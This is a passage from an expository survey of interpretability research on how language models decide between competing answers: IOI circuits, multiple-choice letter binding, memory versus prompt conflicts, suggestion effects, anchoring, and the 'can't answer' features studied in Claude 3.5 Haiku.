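Several circuits can reproduce the same behaviour. In addition to the 26-head circuit, Zhang and colleagues tested automatically discovered IOI circuits with about 260, 402 and 6,498 connections. With average ablation, all of them agreed with GPT-2 small on at least 97.3% of the prompts it answered correctly. The circuits may overlap, but they differ so much in size that agreement on correct answers cannot identify a single one. The model's mistakes distinguished them better, with the largest circuit reproducing 41.7% of those mistakes and the other automatically discovered circuits fewer than 12%.

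Models that behave alike can also differ inside. He et al. compared GPT-2 small with five models of the same architecture, which were trained identically to one another except for their random starting points. All six chose the right name on 98.9% to 99.8% of prompts. At the last word of a prompt, the researchers replaced the output of a few heads with the output those heads produced on a prompt with a different answer, and counted how often the model switched to that answer. To make the model switch more than 90% of the time, they had to replace the output of three heads in GPT-2 small and two in each of the other models. These counts cover the heads that deliver the answer, not the earlier heads that detect the repeated name.

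A circuit found in one model is weak evidence about how another model works. Wang and colleagues briefly examined GPT-2 medium, the next size up, and found that only a few heads directly affected the choice there too. But some of those heads did not attend to the two names, so the larger model probably does something more complicated.

He and colleagues tested seven models, the largest with 7.6 billion parameters, on three tasks: IOI, naming a country's capital, and multiple choice. They confirmed 220 of 223 claims that a given number of heads was enough to carry the answer. Model size did not predict how many heads were needed. For capitals, the model with 1.5 billion parameters needed two, while models from the same family with 0.5 and 3 billion each needed three. The results show that researchers can still locate the last step of a simple choice in models up to about sixty times the size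 of GPT-2 small. They don't show what makes those heads carry one answer rather than another, and explaining that took most of the work in the IOI account.

The gap between successes and errors also appears in larger models. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller and colleagues, 2025) provides shared tasks for comparing methods of finding circuits and scores the circuits at a range of sizes. Zhang and colleagues used six of its combinations of model and task. In the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2, a circuit with 1% of the model's connections reproduced 80.3% of the model's correct choices on difficult science questions, but 54.4% of its wrong ones.

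Some of this gap may arise because errors tend to be choices made by small margins, which any small disturbance can reverse. In Llama-3.1 8B, a circuit with 2% of the connections kept 80.0% of all correct choices and 54.9% of errors. Among correct choices with margins as small as those of the errors, it kept only 46.7%. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the gap remained after the same adjustment, so the circuits for that task are missing something specific to the mistakes.

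## Picking a letter in a multiple-choice question

When GPT-2 small chose between "Mary" and "John", it could copy the answer from the prompt. A multiple-choice question adds a step. Suppose a prompt reads "This object is white. What color is this object?" and lists four lettered options. The model has to work out that "white" is right and then find its letter. Researchers call the second step symbol binding.

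A model can recognize a correct answer and still fail to pick its letter. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested three sizes of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model, on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions with four options each. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 26%, close to chance, when they compared the probabilities of the letters, and 32% when they compared those of the answer texts. The 70-billion-parameter version scored 68% and 65%. On questions that only asked which option matched a given word, the smaller models spread their probability evenly over the four letters, which suggests they had learned to answer with a letter but not how to find the right one.

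This skill can appear quite suddenly during training. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tested saved versions of Olmo 7B on colour questions whose answer was in the prompt. Accuracy rose from near chance to nearly 100% between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps, though the model still did badly on harder questions. GPT-2 small never acquired the skill. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) reports that it answered 6% of similar colour questions correctly, compared with 92% for Llama-3.1 8B. Scores below 25% were possible because the models could output any token. Researchers therefore need models larger than GPT-2 small to study how a model picks a letter.

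### The Chinchilla circuit

Lieberum and colleagues studied Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model with 80 layers of 64 attention heads each, which is much larger than the models in earlier circuit studies. They chose six MMLU topics on which it did well and examined how it finds the letter of the answer. They did not study how it recalls the relevant facts.

They began with direct logit attribution. For each component, they took its contribution to the correct letter's logit and subtracted its average contribution to all four letters, which removes any effect that makes all four more likely. For example, a head that adds 2.0 to A and 0.4 to each of B, C and D has an average of 0.8, so its net effect on A is 1.2. They found that 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLP sublayers), less than 1% of those in the model, accounted for 80% of the total positive effect.

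The researchers then copied the output of all 45 components from one prompt into a run on another prompt with a different correct letter. This recovered most of the model's accuracy, measured against the first prompt's correct letter. The result confirms that these components deliver the letter, but it is weaker evidence of how the model chose it, because the copied activity already contained the choice.

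Three kinds of attention head do most of the work that Lieberum and colleagues could explain:

- **Content gatherers** operate at the last token of the prompt and attend to the end of the correct option's text. The most important is head 18 in layer 24. It contributes little to the letters directly, but replacing its output has a large effect because later heads depend on it. Content gatherers sometimes split their attention between options, perhaps because the model is uncertain.
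- **Correct-letter heads** also operate at the last token, but attend to the label of the correct option and raise that letter's logit. Head 62 in layer 40 has the largest direct effect of any component.
- **Amplification heads** come late in the network and attend to the last few tokens. Lieberum and colleagues infer from this that they strengthen a signal that is already there, but did not test the idea.

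This route makes sense because tokens in these models can't attend to later tokens. The label "(A)" comes before "white", so the activity at the label can't reflect whether "white" is correct. Information about the correct option must first reach the last token, where it shapes the correct-letter heads' queries and therefore which label they attend to.

Parts of the circuit don't fit this pattern. Some of the 32 heads always attend to the same letter, and others attend to all four about equally. Most of the MLP sublayers strongly promote only one or two letters. Almost all of the 45 components have a negative total effect on prompts where B is correct, which the researchers could not explain.

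### Where the account of correct-letter heads breaks down

Lieberum and colleagues also studied what the correct-letter heads match when they select a label. They subtracted the average query from each query and the average key from each key (the vector that a query is compared with), and found that three dimensions of the resulting vectors were enough to preserve the heads' performance. In this space, the keys for the four labels formed the corners of a tetrahedron, and the query for each answer pointed towards the matching corner.

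We can build a simplified version by placing the four labels' keys at (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1). A query at (1, 1, 1) has a dot product of 3 with the first key and −1 with each of the others. Softmax then gives the first label 95% of the attention.

The researchers hypothesized that each corner represents "Nth item in a list". If so, the heads should work equally well with other labels. Changing the separators between options or removing the prompt's introduction made little difference. But when random capital letters such as O, E, B and P replaced A to D, patching attention in the three-dimensional space recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With the labels 1 to 4, Chinchilla itself did badly, and the correct-letter heads seemed to contribute nothing.

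The queries and keys for unfamiliar labels pointed in roughly the right directions but were shorter. In the simplified version, halving the length of both quarters the dot products, to 0.75 and −0.25, and the correct label's share of attention falls from 95% to 48%. So the heads seem to represent an item's place in a list, but also depend on the familiar letters.

A similar shape appears in Llama-3. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (Sun, Kong and colleagues, 2026) found that the output of one middle-layer head falls near one of four corners, depending on which option the model chooses. The paper distinguishes this head from Chinchilla's correct-letter heads.

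### Which layers produce the letter

Wiegreffe and colleagues studied three smaller models, Olmo 7B Instruct, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 1.5B. They took pairs of prompts that asked the same question but swapped the position of the correct option, so the answer was A in one and B in the other. They then copied the residual stream at the last token from one run to the other, one layer at a time.

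In Olmo, which has 32 layers, copying the last token's stream before layer 24 did not change the answer, but copying it from layer 24 onwards did. The researchers traced the effect at layer 24 to a single attention head. The experiment shows when the information reaches the last token, but the decision may have formed earlier. If a head at layer 24 fetches the answer from earlier tokens, replacing the last token's stream at layer 20 has no effect, because the head will still fetch the original answer.

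The letter becomes visible slightly later. Using the logit lens, Wiegreffe and colleagues found that the correct letter's score rose most at layers 26 and 29. Attention heads produced the gap between the correct letter and the others, and only one to four of the 32 heads in each layer had a noticeable effect. The MLP sublayers raised the scores of all four letters together.

Unusual labels delayed the answer in some models. When the options were labelled Q, Z, R and X, Olmo and Qwen first gave some probability to A, B, C and D, which were not in the prompt. Both models switched abruptly to the correct symbols, at layer 29 in Olmo and layer 23 of 28 in Qwen. Patching showed the same delay in Olmo.

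Another experiment on Olmo kept the correct option in the same place and changed only the labels, from letters to numbers. Here too, the important layer was 29 instead of 24. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that layer 24 may encode the position of the correct option, and layer 29 the symbol at that position.

### Separating the option from its symbol

Those experiments examined only the last token, so they could not detect a choice made earlier, while the model processed the options. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, examined earlier tokens in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which has 28 layers, and Qwen3-8B, which has 36. They used colour questions like the one about the white object, and 2,365 school science questions from the ARC-Easy benchmark. Each prompt listed its options on separate lines and ended with "Answer: (".

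They first trained a linear probe on the activity at the line break after each option, to predict whether the model would choose that option. They trained it on the science questions because the colour questions contain the correct answer, such as "white", and a probe trained on them could succeed by detecting the repeated word. The probe was more accurate in deeper layers. Without retraining, it also ranked the chosen option first on every colour question, in layers 12–27 of Llama and 20–35 of Qwen.

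Wong and colleagues used a second probe to identify the winner among all four options, applying it at the line break after the last option and at each token of "Answer: (". At the line break, the probe could identify the winner from the middle layers, before the model had reached the word "Answer". At the "Answer: (" tokens, the probe did poorly until the late layers, where its accuracy rose sharply.

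In this result, the probe could have been detecting either the winning option's position or its letter, because A was always the first option in the training prompts. Wong and colleagues separated the two by shuffling the labels while leaving the options in order, again without retraining. After the last option, the probe still identified the winning option's position in the middle layers, but it didn't identify the new letter at any layer. At the answer tokens, the late layers revealed the new letter but no longer the position.

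For the question about the white object, the two stages would look like this:

| | Usual labels | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Options in order | (A) white, (B) grey, (C) black, (D) brown | (C) white, (A) grey, (D) black, (B) brown |
| Winner readable after the last option, middle layers | First option | First option |
| Winner readable at "Answer: (", late layers | A | C |

Shuffling the labels changes only the last row, which is good evidence that the network represents the winning option separately from its label. This agrees with a finding that Wong and colleagues attribute to Mueller and colleagues, that models compute the correct option's position in the list and then look up the letter at that position.

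### Which early signals affect the answer

To test whether the model uses these signals, Wong and colleagues copied only the part of the activity that a probe reads from one prompt to another. They started with the score at the line break after each option. Suppose the first prompt has "(A) white" and "(B) grey", and the second has "(A) grey" and "(B) white". Copying each letter's score from the first prompt to the second gives "grey" the high score that "white" had, and gives "white" the low one. If the model uses these scores, its answer to the second prompt should move from B towards A.

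In Llama, the copied scores restored 75% of the difference in A's logit when the researchers had moved the option texts, as in this example, and 87% when they had moved the labels. In Qwen, the figures were 38% and 45%. Copying scores between options with the same text had little effect or a negative one. Wong and colleagues take this contrast as a sign that the score is linked to the symbol. But a score that simply marks an option as correct would produce the same contrast, because copying from "white" to "white" replaces one high score with another.

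By contrast, copying the signal for the overall winner had almost no effect on the answer when done after the last option, although the probe could read the signal there. Copying it had a large effect only at the end of the prompt, especially at the final "(". The experiment therefore gives no evidence that the model has committed to an option at the earlier position. The model may also use a form of the signal that the probe doesn't capture.

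The model could instead return to the individual options when it reaches the last token. In *Listening to the Wise Few*, Tulchinskii, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2024) found middle-layer heads that do something like this, attending from the last token to the line break after the correct option. When the researchers set the output of these heads to zero in Llama-3.1 8B, its accuracy fell to near chance. As a comparison, they also removed the same number of random heads.

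These heads can also favour the right option when the model outputs the wrong letter. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible sentence endings, the option that best matched one head's query was correct 64.0% of the time, while the model's letter was correct only 39.2% of the time. The researchers picked that head using a small set of questions with known answers, so the result doesn't show that the model itself could have selected it. The gap was much smaller in the version trained to follow instructions, where the head's option was correct 71.5% of the time and the model's letter 68.4%.

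None of this shows that the options compete. Wong and colleagues changed the scores of two options at once, so we can't tell from their experiment whether raising one lowers the other. They found that activity at a label varies with whether the previous option was correct, which suggests that the model may keep a record of the best option so far. They did not test whether the model uses such a record.

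### How a logit lens can date the choice too late

A researcher who looks only for "A" or "B" with a logit lens will miss the option until the network has converted it to a letter. Made-up readings for the white object show the problem:

| Layer | Probe after the last option: probability of "first option" | Logit lens at "(": A minus B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.0 |
| 14 | 0.92 | 0.1 |
| 18 | 0.95 | 0.0 |
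| 22 | 0.80 | 0.4 |
| 26 | 0.45 | 3.1 |

A first leads B by at least 1 at layer 26, so a researcher using that threshold would date the choice to that layer. The probe, however, detects the winning option at layer 14, and at an earlier token. The probe's later decline does not necessarily mean that the model's choice has changed. Wong and colleagues saw a similar decline and suggest that the information no longer has to stay at the line break once attention heads have moved it to the answer tokens.

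Wiegreffe and colleagues warn that a negative logit-lens result in an early layer is uninformative. Unusual labels make the lens even harder to interpret. A and Q could both stand for the first option, so if Olmo's leading symbol changes from A to Q, its preferred option may not have changed.

The probe shows only that the option is readable at layer 14, not that the model decides there. A test for commitment to an option would have to check separately that the model can still attach the right letter.

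## When two answers compete: memory, prompt and first guess

Some prompts contradict what the model learned in training, unlike the multiple-choice prompts in the last section. GPT-2 small completes "iPhone was developed by" with "Apple". If the prompt is "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", the model has two candidates for the next word, "Google" from the prompt and "Apple" from training. It usually outputs "Google".

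Researchers often say that two answers compete, but the output alone doesn't show whether the answers suppress each other or whether separate components promote each one and the softmax compares the totals.

### A false statement against a remembered fact

In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B, an open model about sixty times larger, on 10,000 prompts of this form. They built the prompts from CounterFact, a dataset that pairs true statements with plausible false ones. GPT-2 scored the false answer above the true one on 96% of prompts, and Pythia on about 70%.

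They first used the logit lens to track both words through the layers of GPT-2. At the last token, the average logit of each word rose steadily, from below 1 in the early layers to about 15 at the end. The false answer's logit was higher after the fifth layer, and the gap then widened. The true answer's logit did not fall as the false one's rose, so there is no sign here that one suppressed the other. This is weak evidence, though, because a rise shared by every token in the vocabulary would hide a relative fall.

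Direct logit attribution then showed that heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 were among those that most favoured the false answer. These are also the three name movers that copy "Mary" in the IOI circuit, so they seem to copy words from the prompt generally. Heads 10.7 and 11.10, the negative name movers from that circuit, strongly favoured the true answer over the false one. They supplied 33% and 37%, respectively, of all the contributions in that direction.

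Both heads attend to the false answer in the prompt and lower its logit by an average of 1.13 and 1.05, more than any other head. They do not promote the true answer.

To test whether these heads affect the choice, Ortu and colleagues multiplied the attention weight from the last token to the false answer in both heads. They changed it after the softmax that produces the weights, so the heads' other weights stayed the same. Multiplying it by five raised the share of prompts on which GPT-2 favoured the true answer from 4% to 50%. The same change to three heads in Pythia raised its share from 30% to 50%. Ablating the two GPT-2 heads lowered GPT-2's share from 4.13% to 0.65%.

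The heads therefore suppress "Google", but these experiments don't show that the memory of "Apple" causes this. *Copy Suppression*, the earlier study of head 10.7, found that the head lowers a word's score when the word appears in the prompt and earlier layers already predict it. On that account, strong support for "Google" triggers its suppression regardless of what the model remembers, so the heads would be limiting copying rather than producing mutual suppression between the two answers.

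### Do the heads suppress falsehoods or copying?

Ortu and colleagues describe the heads as supporting a "factual mechanism". Strengthening the heads should make the model more truthful if they pick out words that the model represents as false. If they instead suppress any copying from the prompt, strengthening them should also make the model less likely to repeat true statements.

Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, tested this by putting the true answer in the prompt, as in "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Apple. iPhone was developed by". Strengthening the heads did damage the answers. GPT-2 gave the true answer on fewer than 90% of prompts when they multiplied the attention by five, and on fewer than 70% at ten times. Pythia also fell below 70% at ten times, and its wrong answers were mostly "the" or "also".

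The damage to true statements was smaller than the effect on false ones, but this doesn't show that the heads are even partly selective. A mechanism that ignores truth would produce the same difference, because a true statement has support from memory as well as from copying. In this invented example, copying adds 6 to the score of the stated word, memory adds 4 to the score of "Apple", and "the" always scores 3. The heads subtract an amount equal to the multiplier from the stated word's score.

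| Multiplier | Prompt states "Google" | Output | Prompt states "Apple" | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Google 5, Apple 4, the 3 | Google | Apple 9, the 3 | Apple |
| 5 | Google 1, Apple 4, the 3 | Apple | Apple 5, the 3 | Apple |
| 10 | Google −4, Apple 4, the 3 | Apple | Apple 0, the 3 | the |

The heads treat both words identically, yet a multiplier of five changes only the answer to the false prompt.

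When the heads suppress the false answer, the true one does not always replace it. In 62% of the GPT-2 prompts, the subject contains the answer, as in a question about who makes the "Honda Aviator". With a multiplier of ten, GPT-2 gave the true answer on 71% of these prompts but on only 23% of the others. On 45% of the others, it gave neither the true answer nor the false one. This is evidence against the idea that the false answer had been holding back a remembered fact, since suppressing it should then have released that fact. Pythia showed a smaller gap between the two kinds of prompt, which suggests that it relied more on memory.

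Campregher and colleagues conclude that the heads suppress copying in general, and the evidence favours this view. However, they amplified the heads far beyond their normal strength, so the experiment doesn't show how often the heads harm a true answer in ordinary use. The dispute is partly about labels, since Ortu and colleagues cite the copy-suppression work as consistent with their own.

### Other wordings, subjects and models

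Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, found that GPT-2's top prediction was the true answer on just 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts in the original data, which should have covered only facts that each model could recall. They rebuilt the datasets and still reproduced the main result. In GPT-2, multiplying the attention by five raised the true answer's share from 5% to 46%.

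The prompt's wording mattered as much as the heads. When the prompt ended with the question "What company developed iPhone? Answer:", GPT-2 gave the true answer about half the time without any intervention. True answers also rose, from 412 to 2,186 out of 10,000, when Campregher and colleagues changed only the first sentence, to the form "Consider iPhone. It was developed by Google." So GPT-2 mostly outputs "Google" because it is completing a repeated sentence, and it does not seem to be following an instruction to redefine anything.

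Both replications found large differences between subject areas. More than half of the original GPT-2 prompts concern cars or computers, whose product names often contain the maker's name. Dotsinski and colleagues found that strengthening the two heads made the true answer win most of the time in those two categories and in "Internet and Telecom", but the false answer still won in every other category.

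In Pythia, head 24.5 favours the false answer when the answer is a place and the true one when it is a language. Its average effect over all prompts is close to zero, and Campregher and colleagues point out that someone analysing the full dataset could easily dismiss it as irrelevant.

The pattern was weaker and appeared later in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers. With the logit lens, Dotsinski and colleagues saw almost no support for either answer in the first 15 layers, and the attention and MLP sublayers contributed little until about layer 23. The last layer alone accounted for roughly half of both final logits. One head, 27.20, clearly favoured the false answer, but support for the true answer was spread over many heads. Turning off head 27.20, or multiplying the attention of the two heads that most favoured the true answer by five, had only a mild effect, raising the true answer's share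 from 15% to 22%.

Llama may spread the computation more widely, or the logit lens may be inaccurate at its earlier layers, which could also produce the sudden jump at the last layer. The late pattern is therefore weak evidence that Llama decides late. Activation patching would test this more directly because it doesn't rely on the lens.

### When the prompt proposes an answer

A model can also favor an answer before anyone suggests one. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) gives the example of a calculator tool that reports 137 for 4 × 28 + 15, which equals 127. If the model was already inclined towards 137, the report reinforces a mistake it was likely to make anyway.

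The researchers measured such inclinations by sampling each model's answers to a problem before showing it any suggestion. They called the model's most common wrong answer the attractor. They then showed the model either the attractor or a matched wrong number and attributed it to a tool or a user.

When the prompt contained no suggestion, the attractor was Llama-3.1-8B's top output token on 48.3% of problems, while the correct answer was the top token on only 13.0%. On 81.7% of problems, the order of the two answers had stopped changing by about layer 24 of 32, though this doesn't mean it had become resistant to change. The study concentrated on problems that the models solve only some of the time, so these figures don't describe arithmetic in general.

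Showing the attractor made it the top token on 97.7% of problems. The researchers measured how far this promoted the attractor and suppressed the correct answer, using each token's rank in the vocabulary on a logarithmic scale. The attractor's rank improved by up to 3.24 units, a factor of about 1,700, while the correct answer's rank moved by at most 0.36 units, a factor of about 2.3. The reported ninefold difference between promotion and suppression is the ratio of these two maximum changes in log units.

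This supports separate promotion, but it doesn't measure suppression cleanly. A token's rank can fall because another token overtakes it, so even the small change in the correct answer's rank may not be suppression. The comparison could also miss real suppression, because it appears to be between prompts that show the attractor and prompts that show another wrong number. If every wrong number suppresses the correct answer equally, the effect would cancel out.

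The earlier preference also survives the suggestion. When Kawada and Kellis blocked attention to the shown number in layers 20–28, the attractor's log-probability moved by 1.43, returning almost to its level without a suggestion. Blocking attention to random parts of the question moved it by only 0.005. The suggestion therefore adds support to the existing preference, and it still does so late in the network.

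To test whether the model simply copies any number it has just read, the researchers kept the same number in the same part of the sentence but presented it as belonging to an unrelated problem. Across 133 problems, Llama adopted the number 33.1% of the time, down from 85.7%, and the boost to the number at the answer position fell from 2.136 to 0.094. So Llama mainly promotes a number that the prompt offers as an answer to the current problem. In Qwen, however, the unrelated number received a larger boost than the proposed one, so this test does not support a general rule.

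### Adding a suggestion to an existing preference

Kawada and Kellis summarise the effect of a suggestion in an equation:

log[p(v)/p(y)] = w · log[q(v)/q(y)] + φ

Here v is the proposed answer and y is any other answer. Their probabilities are q before the suggestion and p after it. The weight w measures how much of the earlier preference survives, and φ measures how strongly the suggestion pushes the model toward v. A model that followed Bayes' rule would have w = 1. In nine models solving arithmetic problems, w was between 0.20 and 0.65.

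For example, suppose the correct answer is twice as probable as 137 and a hundred times as probable as 138. Let φ be 2.

| Proposed answer | Earlier odds against the correct answer | Later chance of choosing it with w = 1 | Later chance with w = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 137 | 1 to 2 | 79% | 85% |
| 138 | 1 to 100 | 7% | 54% |

The chances cover only the proposed answer and the correct one. In both columns, the proposed answer wins more often if the model already found it plausible. But with w = 0.4, the model's earlier preference counts for so little that even an answer it had almost ruled out wins slightly more than half the time.

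The equation describes answers that are promoted separately and then compared, because φ acts only on the proposed answer. The suggestion doesn't need to weaken the other answers. But the researchers fitted the equation to the models' output probabilities, so a good fit doesn't prove that the network computes the answer this way.

A model does not always suppress a suggestion when it can tell that the suggestion is wrong. In arithmetic, a wrong last digit rules out an answer without a full calculation. Researchers found a direction in the activity of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B that separates suggestions with a possible last digit from those with an impossible one. A probe could read this distinction in both models, more accurately in Llama. Steering along the direction raised Gemma's rate of accepting suggestions from 37% to 53% but left Llama's essentially unchanged. Llama represents the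 reason to reject the suggestion, but this signal seems to have little influence on its answer.

### Time to decision, measured in layers

A tempting wrong answer can also come from the model's own knowledge. For example, the capital of Illinois is Springfield, but Chicago is much bigger and better known. In *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025) asked whether language models favour the tempting answer in earlier layers and the correct one in later layers, much as people sometimes seem to favour the tempting answer at first.

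They tested 18 models, from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to Llama-3.1 with 405 billion. The tasks included naming capitals, classifying animals and judging whether arguments are valid. At each layer, they used the logit lens to measure the margin between the correct answer and the tempting one, and computed two quantities:

- **Time to decision** is the layer from which the correct answer stays level or ahead until the output. If the model ends up favouring the wrong answer, the researchers set it to the total number of layers.
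- **Change of mind** is how far the margin recovers from its lowest point, if that point is negative. Any gain above zero does not count.

In a 32-layer model, suppose Springfield's margin over Chicago falls to −2.0, is positive from layer 27 onward and ends at 1.5. The time to decision is 27 and the change of mind is 2.0. If the margin ends at −0.5 instead, the time to decision is 32 and the change of mind is 1.5.

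Both quantities were generally higher when the question had a tempting wrong answer. The change-of-mind measure did not follow this pattern for logical arguments or for sentences that contradict a gender stereotype.

Model size made a clear difference. On the capitals task, GPT-2 ranked the tempting city higher throughout its layers, while the 405-billion-parameter Llama ranked the correct one higher throughout. OLMo-2 13B, a mid-sized model, ranked the tempting city higher in the middle layers and then switched. Across tasks, mid-sized models tended to show the largest shifts from the tempting answer to the correct one. The largest models had the shortest times to decision, and tempting answers delayed them less.

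Accuracy explains some of this pattern. A wrong final answer receives the maximum time to decision, so a model that never gets the answer right scores the same as one that gets it right only at the last layer. This affects the change-of-mind result less. But mid-sized models also showed larger changes on questions without a tempting answer, so competition from a tempting answer can't fully explain their results.

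Adding these measures to a statistical model that already used the network's final output often improved its predictions of people's accuracy and response times. This shows that some questions are hard for both people and networks, but not that both resolve the difficulty in the same way.

Springfield overtaking Chicago also does not show that Springfield suppresses Chicago. If Chicago's logit rises from 8 to 11 while Springfield's rises from 6 to 12.5, Springfield's margin moves from −2.0 to 1.5 even though support for both cities has grown. Hu and colleagues measured the margin and did not intervene on either answer, so separate increases in support for each city would explain their result equally well.

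### A leading diagnosis and its runner-up

In their study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues intervened on a leading alternative. They described to the model a patient who was 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. They then asked which one other symptom to check for. The model answered visual disturbances, which can be a sign of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy.

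An attribution graph showed that the patient's symptoms activated features for pre-eclampsia, which the prompt did not mention, and that these features promoted the question about her vision. Weaker features represented disorders of the gallbladder and bile ducts. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, the model instead asked about decreased appetite, a symptom that fits the gallbladder and bile duct disorders.

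This is good evidence that the model represented a diagnosis before choosing its question, and that the diagnosis influenced the choice. The change of question doesn't show that pre-eclampsia had been suppressing the gallbladder disorder, because it would happen even if the two diagnoses never affected each other. If pre-eclampsia adds 5 to the score of one question and the gallbladder disorder adds 3 to the score of another, removing the 5 makes the second question win without any change to the 3. To show suppression, the features for the gallbladder disorder would have to become more active when pre-eclampsia was removed.

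### Conflicting documents

Systems that search for documents before answering can retrieve two that disagree. In *Hidden Commitment*, Assefa and Cho (2026) gave small models a question and two documents that supported different answers. For example, one document dated the first Pokémon game to 1996 and the other to 1989.

In a Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters, researchers averaged the activity on prompts where the model used the second document and subtracted the average for prompts where it used the first. At layer 13, this difference gave a direction that separated the two choices almost perfectly on new prompts. The direction still tracked the chosen document when the researchers swapped the order, so it did not just reflect position or truth.

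Steering along this direction changed which document the model used. The model normally used the second document on 51.5% of prompts. Steering towards the second document raised this to 74.7%, and steering the other way lowered it to 32.2%, while a random direction had almost no effect. In Gemma 3 1B, the equivalent intervention changed only 28 of 960 answers, compared with 2 for a random direction.

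Assefa and Cho call the signal commitment, but it was clearest while the model was writing the answer and much weaker at the end of the prompt. Steering could also reverse the choice, and they did not test whether reversing it becomes harder after a certain point. Their result shows that the signal can be read and affects the choice, but not that the model has committed to an answer.

It can't show mutual suppression either. The direction is a difference between two averages, so every step towards the second document is also a step away from the first. To test for suppression, an experiment would need to change the support for one document alone and measure the effect on the other.

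Whether the model tells the user about the disagreement appears to depend on something else. Qwen described the conflict in only 35.3% of 1,500 answers, even when the prompt asked it to describe any conflict. The best signal of whether it would do so was at layer 17, before the answer began. Steering along this signal made Qwen mention the conflict in up to 29 of 109 cases where it had not. A second direction, which discouraged Qwen from picking a side, raised this to 46.

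### Irrelevant numbers

A number in the prompt can influence a model's answer even when it is irrelevant to the question. Psychologists call the similar effect in people anchoring, where an arbitrary number pulls later estimates towards it. In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) looked for the parts of a network that carry this effect. They put a number in an irrelevant sentence about a slot machine, then asked a factual question with nine possible answers. In one example, the correct answer was 27 days and the irrelevant number was either 15 or 49, both of which were among the options.

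The researchers measured the margin between the correct option and the option that matched the irrelevant number, first with the number present and then with a string of Xs in its place. The margin was smaller with the number present in all four Qwen and Llama models they tested, which had 7 to 8 billion parameters. The average difference ranged from 0.12 to 7.10.

They then looked for circuits that could restore the margin. The best method for ranking connections between components scored between 0.92 and 0.97, while methods that ranked whole components scored between 0.36 and 0.71. A higher score means that smaller circuits restored more of the margin. The effect seems to depend on particular routes through the network rather than on a few "biased" heads. Each model used almost the same layers for low numbers as for high ones.

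These circuits explain a change in the margin between two options, so they don't show whether the irrelevant number's option gained support or the correct option lost it. Comparing the logits of these two options with those of the other seven could help show which happened.

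## Answering or admitting ignorance

Most prompts in the last section made a model choose between two answers. A model can also decline to answer, with a reply such as "I don't know". Many hallucinations, which are false information that a model presents as fact, occur when a model guesses at a fact it never learned instead of declining. Others don't involve this choice, such as when a model repeats something false that it learned.

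Two accounts of how models choose between answering and admitting ignorance seem to conflict. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, declining appears to be the default, which the model overrides when it recognises the subject of the question. In ten openly available models, support for answering appears to build up first, and support for declining arrives late and is often too weak to prevent an answer.

### Declining by default in Claude 3.5 Haiku

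Lindsey and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Haiku on an unfamiliar name, Michael Batkin. Given the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", outside any conversation format, the model continued with "Pickleball". A guess makes sense here because ordinary text would continue with the name of a sport. When a user asked in a conversation what sport Batkin plays, the model apologised and said it could find no definitive record of him. The researchers attribute the difference to fine-tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

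In an attribution graph for the first word of the apology, features related to sports promoted the names of sports, but a stronger path led to the apology. That path centred on a group of "can't answer" features, which activate when an assistant questions a user's premise or lacks the information to reply. Features that respond to the conversation format activate this group, so it seems to be on by default in every conversation. Features for unfamiliar names activate it further.

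Something must therefore turn these features off when the model can answer. In the graph for the same question about Michael Jordan, features for known entities and known answers inhibited the "can't answer" features, which were weaker or inactive.

When the researchers activated the known-entity and known-answer features in the Batkin prompt, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. Suppressing the known-answer features in the Jordan prompt sometimes made it reply with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" instead of "Basketball".

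The same mechanism can explain an error the model made without intervention. When a user asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. When the user asked about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher who co-wrote the study, the model declined to answer. Several known-entity and known-answer features were active in the Karpathy prompt, though more weakly than in the Jordan prompt. Suppressing them made the "can't answer" features much stronger and eventually made the model decline. Karpathy's name seems to have been familiar enough to switch off the default, even though the model could not recall one of his papers.

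A model could decline to answer when the activity of its "can't answer" features, which can't fall below zero, exceeds the support for its best answer.

| | Batkin | Jordan | Karpathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input from the conversation format | +4 | +4 | +4 |
| Input from unfamiliar-name features | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| Input from known-entity features | 0 | −5 | −3 |
| "Can't answer" activity | 6 | 0 | 1 |
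| Support for the best answer | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| Result | Declines | Answers correctly | Guesses |

The model has equally weak support for an answer about Batkin and about Karpathy. It guesses only about Karpathy because it recognises him.

This is better evidence of competition than any case in the last section, because strengthening the known-entity features both weakened the features that support declining and changed the output. However, the researchers' method guarantees that some effects on features will match the graph, so they give more weight to changes in the model's replies.

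Activating the unfamiliar-name features did not make the model decline to name Jordan's sport, as it should have if those features were enough to restore the default. The interventions that did work needed strengths well above the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

### Known and unknown names in Gemma

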